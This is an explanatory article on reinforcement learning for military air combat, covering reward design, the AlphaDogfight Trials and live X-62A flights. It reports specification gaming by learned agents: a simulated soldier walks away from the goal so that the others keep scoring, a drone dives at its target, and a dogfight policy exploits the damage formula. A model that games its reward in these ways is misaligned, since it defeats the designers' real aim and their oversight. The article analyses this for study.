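The research organisation RAND has trained agents to plan whole missions. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a highly simplified version of suppressing enemy air defences. Aircraft had to deal with a surface-to-air missile site, with help from decoys or from jammers, which interfere with the site's radar. The researchers connected open-source learning software to AFSIM, a standard combat simulator at the US Department of Defense.

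The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft timing their actions to benefit from the jammer's or decoy's effect on the missile site. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward functions could change behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and they urge designers to make sure the function captures both risk and intent.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in the score can have such a large effect. Suppose destroying the site earns 10 points and losing the strike aircraft subtracts 10. If the jammer keeps its distance, the mission destroys the site 80% of the time and loses the jammer 30% of the time. If the jammer flies close to the site, those figures rise to 85% and 90%. Either way, the strike aircraft is lost 10% of the time. Which tactic scores higher on average then depends on the penalty for losing the jammer.

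| Penalty for losing the jammer | Jammer flies close | Jammer keeps its distance | Nobody attacks | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0 | Fly the jammer close |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 0 | Keep the jammer at a distance |
| 25 | −15.0 | −0.5 | 0 | Do not attack |

With no penalty for losing a jammer, the agents sacrifice nine jammers in ten to raise mission success by five percentage points. A penalty of one point is enough to stop this. If the designer sets the penalty at 25 points, perhaps to account for the jammer's crew, the best policy is not to attempt the mission. Each option's score changes smoothly with the penalty, but the best policy changes abruptly when one option's score overtakes another's. A designer who tried only 0 and 25 would see a reckless policy and one that never attempts the mission, and might not guess that a value in between produces a sensible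 one.

Real missions offer little help in choosing the number. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few missions against air defences compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded. With hardly any failures on record, researchers cannot infer how much risk a commander would have accepted.

In a later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024), Scholl, Briggs and colleagues trained an agent to plan routes through defended airspace and compared it with conventional optimisation. The learned planner usually did worse on a fixed problem, though it could respond faster when new threats appeared. They recommend using learned planners for quick suggestions that operators then evaluate.

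### Two soldiers on the goal, one walking away

Aris, Ustun and Kumar wanted more realistic computer-controlled enemies for military exercises (*Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to React to an Ambush for Military Simulations*, 2024). Aris worked at a US Army simulation centre, and Ustun and Kumar at the University of Southern California. In one scenario, three simulated soldiers had to reach a goal while staying hidden from a stationary enemy.

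The first score gave the soldiers points for getting closer to the goal and took points away when the enemy could see them. The soldiers tended to stop moving. Aris and colleagues explain that a penalty that comes with exploring usually produces "catatonic" agents. An untrained soldier that wanders about is often seen and rarely reaches the goal, so standing still scores better than anything else it has tried.

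The researchers therefore replaced the penalty for being visible with a reward for being hidden. Whether the score takes away 1 point for each visible step or gives 1 point for each hidden step, a hidden step is worth 1 point more than a visible one. But the reward version gives 1 more point than the penalty version at every step, whatever the soldier does. In an episode of fixed length, those extra points would not change which behavior scores best. When the soldiers can end the episode by arriving, the extra points give them a reason to take longer.

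A similar reward caused the strangest result. The episode ended only when all three soldiers were close to the goal. To stop the first arrivals from wandering off before the others caught up, the researchers rewarded soldiers for staying on the goal. Two soldiers then learned to stand there for the whole episode while the third walked in the opposite direction, which kept the episode going and let the other two keep collecting points. Aris and colleagues describe this as a cooperative strategy, which is accurate in terms of the score.

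Suppose an episode can last 200 steps, a team of three soldiers can reach the goal after 50, and each soldier on the goal earns the team 1 point per step. Two soldiers standing there for the remaining 150 steps earn 300 points. If all three arrive at step 50, the episode ends and the team gets only its final bonus. If that bonus is 100 points, the team earns three times as many points by sending one soldier away as by completing the mission.

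Aris and colleagues raised the final reward so that it was always higher than the total from standing around. In the example, 310 points would be enough. But the third soldier could then stay away until step 200, the last moment, and earn the team nearly 300 points for waiting plus the 310-point bonus. Whether waiting is the better strategy depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, waiting one more step earns 2 points but reduces the value of the bonus by 3.1, so the soldiers should finish at once. At 0.999, the reduction is only 0.31, so they should wait. Nothing in the published account suggests that the real agents found this second loophole. But a repair can remove the fault somebody saw and leave a similar one, which may appear only after the time limit or a training setting changes.

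Letting the enemy shoot worked better. Learning became more stable, and the researchers no longer needed a reward for hiding. Dead soldiers could not collect the reward for reaching the goal, so soldiers had enough incentive to avoid being seen. Visibility had only been a substitute for the danger of being shot, which the simulator could represent directly.

### A drone that dived at its target

In *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, Lehman, Hackett and Valasek at Texas A&M University trained a simulated fixed-wing drone to keep a ground target in view. The drone's camera could not swivel and pointed to the side and slightly down, so the natural way to watch a stationary target was to circle it.

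The score depended only on the distance d between the target and the centre of the image:

r = (1 − d / d_max)²

The score ranged from 1 for a perfectly centred target to 0 for a target in the corner. The episode ended when the target left the image or the aircraft went beyond its safety limits. The drone repeatedly learned to dive at the target. The formula did not include height, so the drone was not penalised for losing it.

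Lehman and colleagues report that reward and episode length, which researchers normally watch to see whether training is going well, both looked stable and did not reveal the problem. Both accurately reflected how well the agent was doing by the score, and diving scored well.

The researchers tried several repairs. A more suitable aircraft model helped, but the drone still spiralled down. A penalty for large changes in height greatly reduced the dives, but episodes remained too short, and many flights still began to dive before levelling off. The researchers then compared four learning algorithms, which earned similar rewards in very different ways. Some cut the engine at once, and others went straight to full throttle. Episodes stayed at around 400 steps with all four, even as the reward rose, so Lehman and colleagues concluded that the score was a poor match for the real aim of tracking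 a target for a long time.

More changes to the score roughly doubled episode length, but the drone still did not learn to circle. The largest improvements came from changing what the agent controlled. The researchers first added a conventional flight controller, so the agent no longer moved the control surfaces itself. They then limited it to choosing the bank angle, and finally had it choose twice a second instead of 100 times. Together the changes made the average episode about 49 times as long and eliminated crashes into the ground. The final agent could also follow a target that moved at random.

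The slower rate of decisions probably mattered because of discounting. Diving earned a reward immediately, while circling earned one only after the several seconds a turn takes to bring the target back towards the centre of the image. At 100 decisions a second, a reward three seconds away is 300 steps in the future, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to about 5% of its value. At two decisions a second, it is six steps away and keeps 94%.

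Unexpected behaviour can be useful. Lehman and colleagues recall an earlier flight test in which a target moved unexpectedly and a learned policy kept it in view by gradually moving farther away. The human operator had expected the policy to circle the other way and find the target again later. The same training process also produced the dive, and in both cases a person had to decide whether the unexpected behaviour was a fault.

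### How the score and the goal come apart

The soldiers and the drone are both examples of specification gaming. Let R be the score the software calculates and U the result the designer wants. R and U often rise together early in training, when the agent is incompetent and almost any improvement helps. Later, the agent may find a policy that increases R but reduces U.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Skalse and colleagues' formal version of the idea. A reward function R is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward U, and most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. For the soldiers, R was higher when one walked away, while U, getting everyone to the goal, was lower. For the drone, R was as high in a dive as in a well-flown circle, but U depended on the aircraft being able to keep watching.

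Toubman's win-only score failed for a different reason. Luck affected individual results so much that the learner often reinforced the wrong rules, which can happen even when a score is right on average. The agents did not find a loophole, and winning was close to what the score was meant to capture.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides loopholes into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, and the remedy is to change what it rewards. In the second, the score is reasonable but the simulation has a bug or lacks a constraint, so the remedy is to change the simulation. Toubman mentions an example of the second kind, an agent that learned to play an Atari game and found two bugs, one of them previously unknown, that gave it an unlimited score.

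The soldier experiment belongs to both groups. Aris and colleagues changed the score, but they could instead have changed the simulated world, for example by ending the episode a few steps after the first arrival. Letting the enemy shoot was also a change to the world. The distinction can help a designer of engagement policies find the cause of a problem. A policy may fire too readily because the penalty in its score is too low, or because firing had no consequences in the world where it trained.

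### Why detailed scores are tempting

Rewarding only the final result avoids the trouble that added points cause, but an untrained agent may never reach that result. Suppose success requires five correct choices in a row, and a random agent makes each with a probability of one in ten. It will succeed about once in 100,000 episodes, and until then every episode gets the same score of zero. An agent that moves a drone's control surfaces at random will almost never fly a full circle around a target.

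Toubman's win-only score did well partly because this problem hardly arose. The aircraft recombined tactics that people had already written, so they won some fights from the start. In the 2015 version, the team won about 30% of its fights against the evasive opponent early in training. The score's success is therefore weak evidence that such a simple score would work for agents that have to learn to fly and fight from nothing.

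Partial credit gives such an agent something to learn from, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey about training language models, describes every added reward component as something new for the policy to exploit. Toubman mentions a robotic hand that was learning to stack blocks and received a reward for grasping one. It learned a grasp that made stacking impossible.

Another air-combat design that Toubman reviews shows how to check for this with simple arithmetic. Leuenberger and Wiering gave their agent 5 points for each bullet that hit the enemy, and five hits destroyed it, so a kill was worth 25 points. They also gave the agent up to 0.1 points per step for altitude, to keep it from falling out of the sky. At maximum altitude, 250 steps of flying earn as much as a kill. Whether that matters depends on the length of the fights and the discount factor, and Toubman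 does not report that the agent loitered. But before training begins, a designer can compare the final reward with the most an agent could earn by never finishing, which would have exposed the soldiers' loophole.

There is also a mathematical way to add points safely. Toubman and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, which proved that one form of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

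F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A soldier who steps towards the goal gains potential and receives points. Stepping back loses the same number, apart from discounting. If the potential is always zero at the end of an episode, the extra points add up to the same total for every episode that starts in the same place, whatever the agent does in between. They can help the agent learn sooner, but it cannot collect more of them by loitering. Aris and colleagues gave points at every step for where the agent was, rather than for its change in position.

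The guarantee covers only the added points. The policy that was best under the original score stays best, whatever that score omits. The guarantee would not have saved the drone, whose original score rewarded centring the target but left out height. The proof by Oh and colleagues in the missile-defence study has the same limit. It shows that their interception points could not make a worse policy look better, but it judges policies only by the defenders' own survival.

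Designers can also make the final reward easier to reach without adding points. Aris and colleagues first taught their soldiers to walk to a goal and only then added an enemy. Lehman and colleagues gave the agent fewer and simpler choices. Toubman describes hindsight experience replay, in which the agent learns from a failed episode as if the state it reached had been its goal. Each of these methods has drawbacks. For example, restricting an agent's choices gives up some of the inventiveness that made learning attractive, because a drone that controls only its bank angle cannot discover a better way to use its throttle.

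The most successful repairs also made the training reflect the fight more accurately, so the agent had less to gain from the difference between the score and the goal. Toubman rewarded the quality of a shot instead of its result, which could be lucky or unlucky, and Aris and colleagues replaced a measure of visibility with an enemy that shoots. This approach works when the simulator can represent what matters. A missile's probability of a kill is easy to compute in a simulator that defines it by the distance the missile flew. The military value of a target, or the harm from striking the wrong one, is much harder to represent.

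### Faults that nobody is looking for

Defenders of the method can fairly point out that researchers found all these faults in simulation, where no real aircraft crashed and nobody was hurt, and repaired most of them. Simulators exist so that agents can make such mistakes safely, and a team that finds a loophole, closes it and trains again is doing ordinary engineering. Written rules have bugs too. On this view, the soldiers and the diving drone are evidence that the process works.

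That is a good argument for faults like the ones in these experiments, which were frequent and easy to recognise once somebody looked. A soldier walking away from the goal is plainly wrong, and so is a drone heading for the ground. The researchers already knew what good behaviour looked like, so they could see when the agents departed from it.

Even so, the researchers needed more than the training score to discover these problems. Lehman and colleagues found the dive by examining the flights themselves. Toubman could tell that the intermediate rewards did not help because the experiment measured wins separately from the score. If each team had reported only its own reward, the averages would not have been comparable, since a loss could earn 0.25 under one formula and nothing under another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, as a general practice, logging the real measures of the task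 separately from the training reward.

However, somebody must first think of what a separate measure should track. Lehman and colleagues could add height to their records because they had seen the drone dive. Scholl and colleagues warn that people unfamiliar with mission planning may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so cannot write a suitable reward function. The people best able to build the learning software may therefore fail to notice that a formation has left its flank open or that a shot was unlawful. The study recommends training specialists who understand both fields.

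People can watch the agents for behavior that nobody thought to measure, but they can watch very few fights. Toubman asked five F-16 instructors to judge recorded fights between pilots and computer-controlled opponents. The plan was for each instructor to assess 33 recordings in three hours, but a trial run showed that this was impossible, so Toubman cut the pool to 16 recordings and gave each instructor ten. If a policy did something unacceptable in one fight out of a hundred, there would be only a 15% chance that at least one of the 16 recordings showed it.

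Software can check far more fights. About 3,000 simulated fights give a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs once in a thousand, and flying that many with real aircraft would not be feasible. But people must specify what the software counts, such as friendly aircraft shot down or flights below a certain height. It cannot search for "anything a sensible commander would object to", and it will find no attacks on civilians if the simulation contains no civilians.

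The problem grows with the size of the task. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), another RAND study, considered using reinforcement learning for command decisions above the level of a single fight. It found that the training becomes harder to define precisely as applications broaden, and that people are likely to distrust systems handling processes too large for a human to evaluate. It recommends starting with narrow problems. A person can see at a glance that a drone is diving, but experienced officers might disagree about whether a plan for dozens of aircraft accepted too much risk to one of them.

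Researchers may also measure a behaviour and decide to keep it. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a score that punished agents for hitting their own side, to make them more cautious. The researchers compared this score with the basic one in two-against-two aircraft fights. They concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can still improve combat performance, which they took as support for the basic score.

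That conclusion is reasonable within the simulator, where an aircraft shot down by its own side counts the same as one shot down by the enemy, and the tactics that win more often are better. Air forces see it differently. They may accept winning less often to avoid killing their own pilots, and they would want to decide how much less often. Further testing would not correct the policy, because it has no fault by the measure the researchers chose.

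## The AlphaDogfight Trials: a simulated pilot that won by head-on attack

In August 2020 a learned policy beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated gunfights. It won largely by flying straight at the pilot's aircraft and keeping its nose on target, a form of attack that American pilots are not allowed to practise in training. These were the final fights of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest started the year before by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The policy may have learned a better way to fight, or it may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring and the simulator.

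### A gunfight without a trigger

DARPA meant the contest to reduce the risk of a larger programme that would later put such software into real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account. The eight teams were Aurora, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

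At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. By the second, in January 2020, their moves reminded pilots of basic fighter manoeuvres, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final. In both trials the agents fought opponents that the laboratory supplied. The agents fought each other in May, at an event DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the final.

Each fight set two identical simulated F-16s against each other at close range. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, describe the rules. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed to within about 1 degree of the opponent at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

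D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate rose from 0 at a range of 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, and there was no damage at closer range. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The agents also had no trigger to pull. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that teaching an agent when to fire is hard because the data are "really sparse". The only other aircraft was always an enemy. The contest therefore tested flying and aiming, but not the decision whether to shoot.

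### How the laboratory trained its own agents

The laboratory supplied opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. Better ones followed scripts and could, for instance, slow sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The strongest, AlphaMav0, learned by self-play without human input.

In self-play, the newest agent fought opponents from a store of frozen agents, which were copies of earlier versions that no longer learned. The software chose these opponents at random but usually made the more skilful ones more likely to be picked, so that most fights were hard but varied.

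The software compared skill using Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate strength from results. A chess player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about three out of four, counting a draw as half a win. The software also measured the newest agent's win rate at intervals. When that rate reached a set threshold, the software put a frozen copy of the agent in the store and continued training the agent as the next version.

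The store of old versions helps to prevent an agent from repeatedly learning and forgetting the same skills. If it trained only against its latest copy, it might learn to beat a head-on attacker, then lose that skill while learning to beat an opponent that runs away. As long as it keeps fighting old versions, it loses fights when it forgets how to beat them.

The tasks became harder in the same way. Each time the agent reached the required share of wins, the software moved it one step closer to the full dogfight. This helped untrained agents learn even though the simulator gave its true score only at the end of a fight. DeMay and colleagues preferred graded tasks to reward shaping because, they write, shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour.

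The competitors used related methods. Lockheed's agent trained against itself and 30 other opponents, and faced the difficult ones more often. Heron built a league of 102 agents with different rewards, controls and neural networks, and trained for about five weeks. Aviation Week reported that the training involved billions of dogfights and was equivalent to 30 years in an F-16. Thirty years is less than a billion seconds, so the billions were probably individual training steps.

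### The knockout rounds and the human pilot

The final lasted from 18 to 20 August 2020, and the public watched online. The teams fought the laboratory's agents and each other for two days, and the best four then entered a knockout with 20 fights per match.

| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron against Aurora | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |

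Over the whole event, Heron's agent shot down other software 213 times and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

Heron's agent then met a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and had watched the earlier rounds. The agent's policy was fixed, but Banger could adapt. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to draw the agent down to the 1,000-foot limit. Heron's agents had flown below that limit in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. This time the agent stayed above it and won, and Banger did not get a shot in any of the five fights.

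Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that wins only 55% of such fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so luck is a poor explanation.

### Why the head-on attack paid

The damage formula explains much of Heron's success. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 370 knots each, so the gap closes by about 1,250 feet per second. Each starts with a health of 1, and the shooter's aim is perfect. The damage from one pass then depends only on how close the shooter gets before breaking off.

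| Distance at which the shooter breaks off | Total damage done | Time left before a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.16 | 1.6 seconds |
| 1,000 feet | 0.64 | 0.8 seconds |
| 800 feet | 0.77 | 0.64 seconds |
| 500 feet | 1.00 | 0.4 seconds |

A single two-second head-on pass can win the fight, but more than a third of the damage comes between 1,000 and 500 feet, when a collision is less than a second away. Attacking from behind allows much more time to shoot, but the attacker first has to get behind an opponent flying an identical aircraft.

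This fits the way Lockheed lost. Its agent hit Heron's 7% more often, but on average from farther away, where each hit did less damage. It seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to be better placed for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. In the example, the first aircraft to break off would deal 0.77 damage and take 1.00. Heron's aircraft did tend to finish these fights with little health left.

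Pope and colleagues suspect that a training setting made their agent too cautious. They had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting. No single pass could then decide a fight, so a good position for the next pass was worth more in training than in the contest.

Their work is also direct evidence that the reward determined the direction of attack. Lockheed's agent switched between three learned policies. The team rewarded one for getting behind the opponent, and it learned to do that. For the other two, the team replaced this term with a reward for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The contest's score counted only the damage an agent dealt. Lockheed added a penalty for being hit, but its agent still took head-on shots against the human pilot.

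Better aim decided who survived such an exchange, and the simulator made precise aim easier than it would be in the air by giving each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and health. At 3,000 feet, 1 degree corresponds to about 52 feet, roughly the length of an F-16, so a sensor error of little more than a degree could have made the agent miss. The laboratory tried to give Banger equivalent information on a display, but a person has to read a display before acting on it. DeMay and colleagues call the contest's perfect information unrealistic.

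Bell also credits Heron's smooth control. Its agent moved the controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to move them 50 times, and it had to anticipate its own path about three seconds ahead. When two aircraft flew nose to nose, the steadier one did damage in the fractions of a second when the other was off target.

### The training rules it would have broken

Aviation Week describes two safety limits for American pilots in training that the simulator left out. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out shots from near the opponent's nose. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said both aircraft were breaking these limits "routinely", which means Banger broke them too. Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

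The US Navy has similar rules for student pilots. According to Navy Flight Manuals, an online collection of training texts, students may not make gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose, which appears to be the same angular limit measured from the other end. They also may not make gun attacks from closer than 1,000 feet. Heron's agent kept attacking inside 800 feet, so it would have broken that rule as well.

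These limits prevent accidents, but keeping a distance also makes sense in war. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues do not list debris or collisions among the ways to lose a fight, so an agent could learn to fly at any distance from its opponent, however close, as long as it did not get shot.

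### Better tactics or a product of the simulator

Supporters of the agent can reply that training limits are not a measure of good tactics. Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering* makes clear that the 500-foot rule is for training, and that in real combat pilots have to consider their adversary. Banger thought the rules had built habits, and that the AI exploited a human pilot's reluctance to risk a collision or take a head-on shot. In a real war, Banger said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". An air force might also accept risks with an uncrewed aircraft.

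Habits from safety training cannot explain Heron's other victories, because its rivals' software had no such training. Those agents had trained for the same contest with the same perfect information, and most still lost heavily, so Heron's agent was clearly better at this task.

In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot, suggests that the AI may have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and mentions some peculiar behaviour in the fights. The published rules already favoured the head-on attack, though, so no such artifact is needed to explain it. They rewarded damage at close range most and did not penalise near misses.

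Losing a fight also had little consequence in the contest, because every fight began with a new aircraft. Heron's 16 losses to other software were 7% of its fights that ended in a kill. A pilot who faced those odds in every fight would have about a 23% chance of surviving 20 of them. Pope and colleagues argue that their more cautious agent would make a better wingman where self-preservation matters most. They had an interest in this argument because they had lost the final, but the survival odds support it.

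Later research shows that the head-on attack depends on having the better aim, without which the odds are close to even. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the Swiss air-combat study that tested penalties for friendly fire, the trained agents' few remaining losses mostly came when two aircraft faced each other and fired at the same time, each equally likely to destroy the other.

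Both readings are partly right. The head-on attack worked very well in the simulator, and it might also work for an uncrewed aircraft with very good sensors. But the contest did not vary the quality of the information, the damage formula or the penalty for a near miss, so it cannot show how much of the advantage would remain if any of them changed. Pope and colleagues listed a more realistic simulator, with imperfect information and randomised conditions, first among their next steps. DARPA's programme went on to real flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16.

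### Larger fights in 2025 and 2026

Simulation research has since moved on to teams of aircraft, fights beyond visual range and agents that command other agents. But one-against-one fights still dominate work on learned combat beyond visual range, according to Dantas and colleagues. Their Brazilian agents fought two against two with missiles, and their most successful algorithm settled faster when both aircraft shared one learned policy than when the policy controlled only the leader. They could not compare their agents directly with earlier ones, most of which run on different simulators that outsiders cannot use. AlphaDogfight avoided this problem by having every team compete in the same simulator.

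The Swiss researchers split control between two levels of policies. A "commander" policy chooses whether each aircraft escapes or attacks a particular opponent, and lower-level policies control the flying and shooting. The fighting policy trained first against stationary targets, then randomly moving ones, then scripted opponents, and finally earlier versions of itself. Although it trained in two-against-two fights, its share of wins held steady or rose slightly in fights of up to five against five. As in AlphaDogfight, the agents had perfect information. The simulation also kept the aircraft at a constant altitude.

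Black and Darken are more pessimistic about larger simulations. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (December 2025), they write that reinforcement learning works in small combat simulations but that "scaling up often leads to poor performance". They base this on six studies from 2020 to 2024, all either theses from the Naval Postgraduate School, where Darken teaches, or papers with Darken as an author. Other groups still need to confirm the pattern.

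Their own experiment used a simple wargame on a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, with six or nine units on each side. It tested every method against the same scripted opponent.

| What controlled the units | Average score |
|---|---|
| A learned policy that moved each unit | −603 |
| The script, playing against itself | −1 |
| A learned manager that directed scripted units | +490 |

The manager chose an area for each group of three units, and scripts did the moving and fighting. The result strongly supports this division of labour, at least on the training maps, which were also the test maps. It is weaker evidence about scaling to larger boards, because the experiment used only one board size, although Black and Darken report that learned control of single units had worked in their earlier experiments on boards of up to 5 by 5. They also stopped training at 10 million steps, while the learning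 curves were still rising, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

A larger board is much harder because the units can be arranged on it in far more ways. Six different units can stand on 25 hexagons in about 128 million ways, and on 100 hexagons in about 858 billion. The learned manager avoids most of this growth because it receives any board as a 7-by-7 grid of squares.

The Swiss policies had a similar advantage, because each aircraft's fighting policy observes only the nearest opponent and the nearest friend. Its input is therefore the same in a fight of ten aircraft as in a fight of four. When the researchers let their best commander consider three opponents instead of two, its win rate in three-against-three fights fell from 63.7% to 48.2%. The number of units may matter less than how much each policy has to consider.

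A newer test in *AGAMOTTO* (2026) supports the warning about size. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a model of a US Army training area of roughly 1,200 square miles. After nearly four hours of training, the rewards had levelled off, but the squad had never destroyed the enemy. *AGAMOTTO* concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough to produce battle plans in the few hours a small unit has.

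The scoring may also have contributed to the failure. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, and every decision that brought the soldiers closer to it earned 0.002. In a version of the test without a separate bonus for exploring, the squad killed nobody but averaged 8.20 points, which can only have come from approaching the enemy. The discount factor was 0.99, so a victory 1,000 steps away was worth about 0.0002 points to the learner, a tenth of the reward for the next step forward. A larger map makes this problem worse because victory is farther away.

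Of the five versions tested, the one with the highest average reward, 8.66, killed nobody. The only version that killed, about once per episode, averaged 2.04, partly because it had fewer ways to earn points. As a remedy, *AGAMOTTO* proposes starting from the human leader's plan and letting the agent improve on it, but does not test this approach.

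## Learned agents in real fighter aircraft: the X-62A and Gripen E flights

Two years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents from the same DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Two more projects followed in 2025. Have Remy trained agents to evade missiles, also for the X-62A, and the German company Helsing put its agent Centaur in a Swedish Gripen E. In all three projects, a learned policy controlled a real aircraft, but the weapons were simulated. The flights are therefore good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can fly a real jet, but much weaker evidence that it would fight well or attack the right target.

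### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The first ACE flights took place in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents took turns flying the X-62A: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had run the AlphaDogfight contest. DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft first but skipped that stage. The X-62A manoeuvred against computer-simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary.

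The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for combat beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' agents in minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as expected.

By September 2023, ACE had flown 21 test flights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force account, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test periods.

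In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The agent first flew defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at what the Air Force described as a closure rate of 1,200 miles per hour. At that rate, they would have collided in a little over a second if neither had turned away.

Kohler's total of 21 flights appears to include these dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfight phase. Kohler reports that during the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

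Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the Air Force Test Pilot School, withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng said in 2024 that the company's fighter agent won 99.9% of its engagements. Because the flight results are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the agent wins at a similar rate in real aircraft.

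### What the agents learned and what people wrote

The agents learned how to manoeuvre. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. Its company account, *Autonomy for the World*, describes a similar method in which agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents. Before a live flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive.

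People wrote the software around the agents. Johns Hopkins APL developed the simulated weapons, the training rules, the safety protocols and the framework that connects every developer's agent to the jet. The X-62A also had coded "safety trips", which limited how the aircraft could fly, guarded against collisions and restricted the use of weapons.

A hand-written limit of this kind can be mathematically precise. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes one that uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The usual condition is

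dh/dt ≥ −α h

Suppose h is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 200 feet per second when it is 2,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 20 feet per second when it is 200 feet above. The filter leaves commands that meet the condition unchanged and alters any others just enough to meet it, so the aircraft can approach the minimum altitude but not cross it, whatever the policy has learned.

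*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024. Human pilots flew the aircraft, and some deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter passed all 14 test points. It works for limits that people can define with measured quantities, such as height and speed, but nobody can write a comparably exact formula for whether a radar contact is an airliner.

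In the ACE dogfights, the agent manoeuvred into firing position on its own, and Shield AI included shooting accuracy in its performance measures. But the guns were simulated and the only opponent was an F-16 flown for that purpose, so no person or machine had to decide whether to attack.

### Two omissions the programme had to repair

The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulation at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before the live flights. Without such a rule, an agent could learn to win with turns that would break a real F-16, and its training score would not reflect the damage.

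Test pilots discovered the second omission in flight, when Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties the speed of approach to the distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

This may be better described as a gap in the scoring than as a difference between simulation and real flight, which is how Shield AI presents it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the jet responded to the controls in a way the agent had not met. The agent flew an approach that had scored well in training, and pilots who had to fly near it objected. Aggressive closing had also won the AlphaDogfight Trials, where a near miss carried no penalty.

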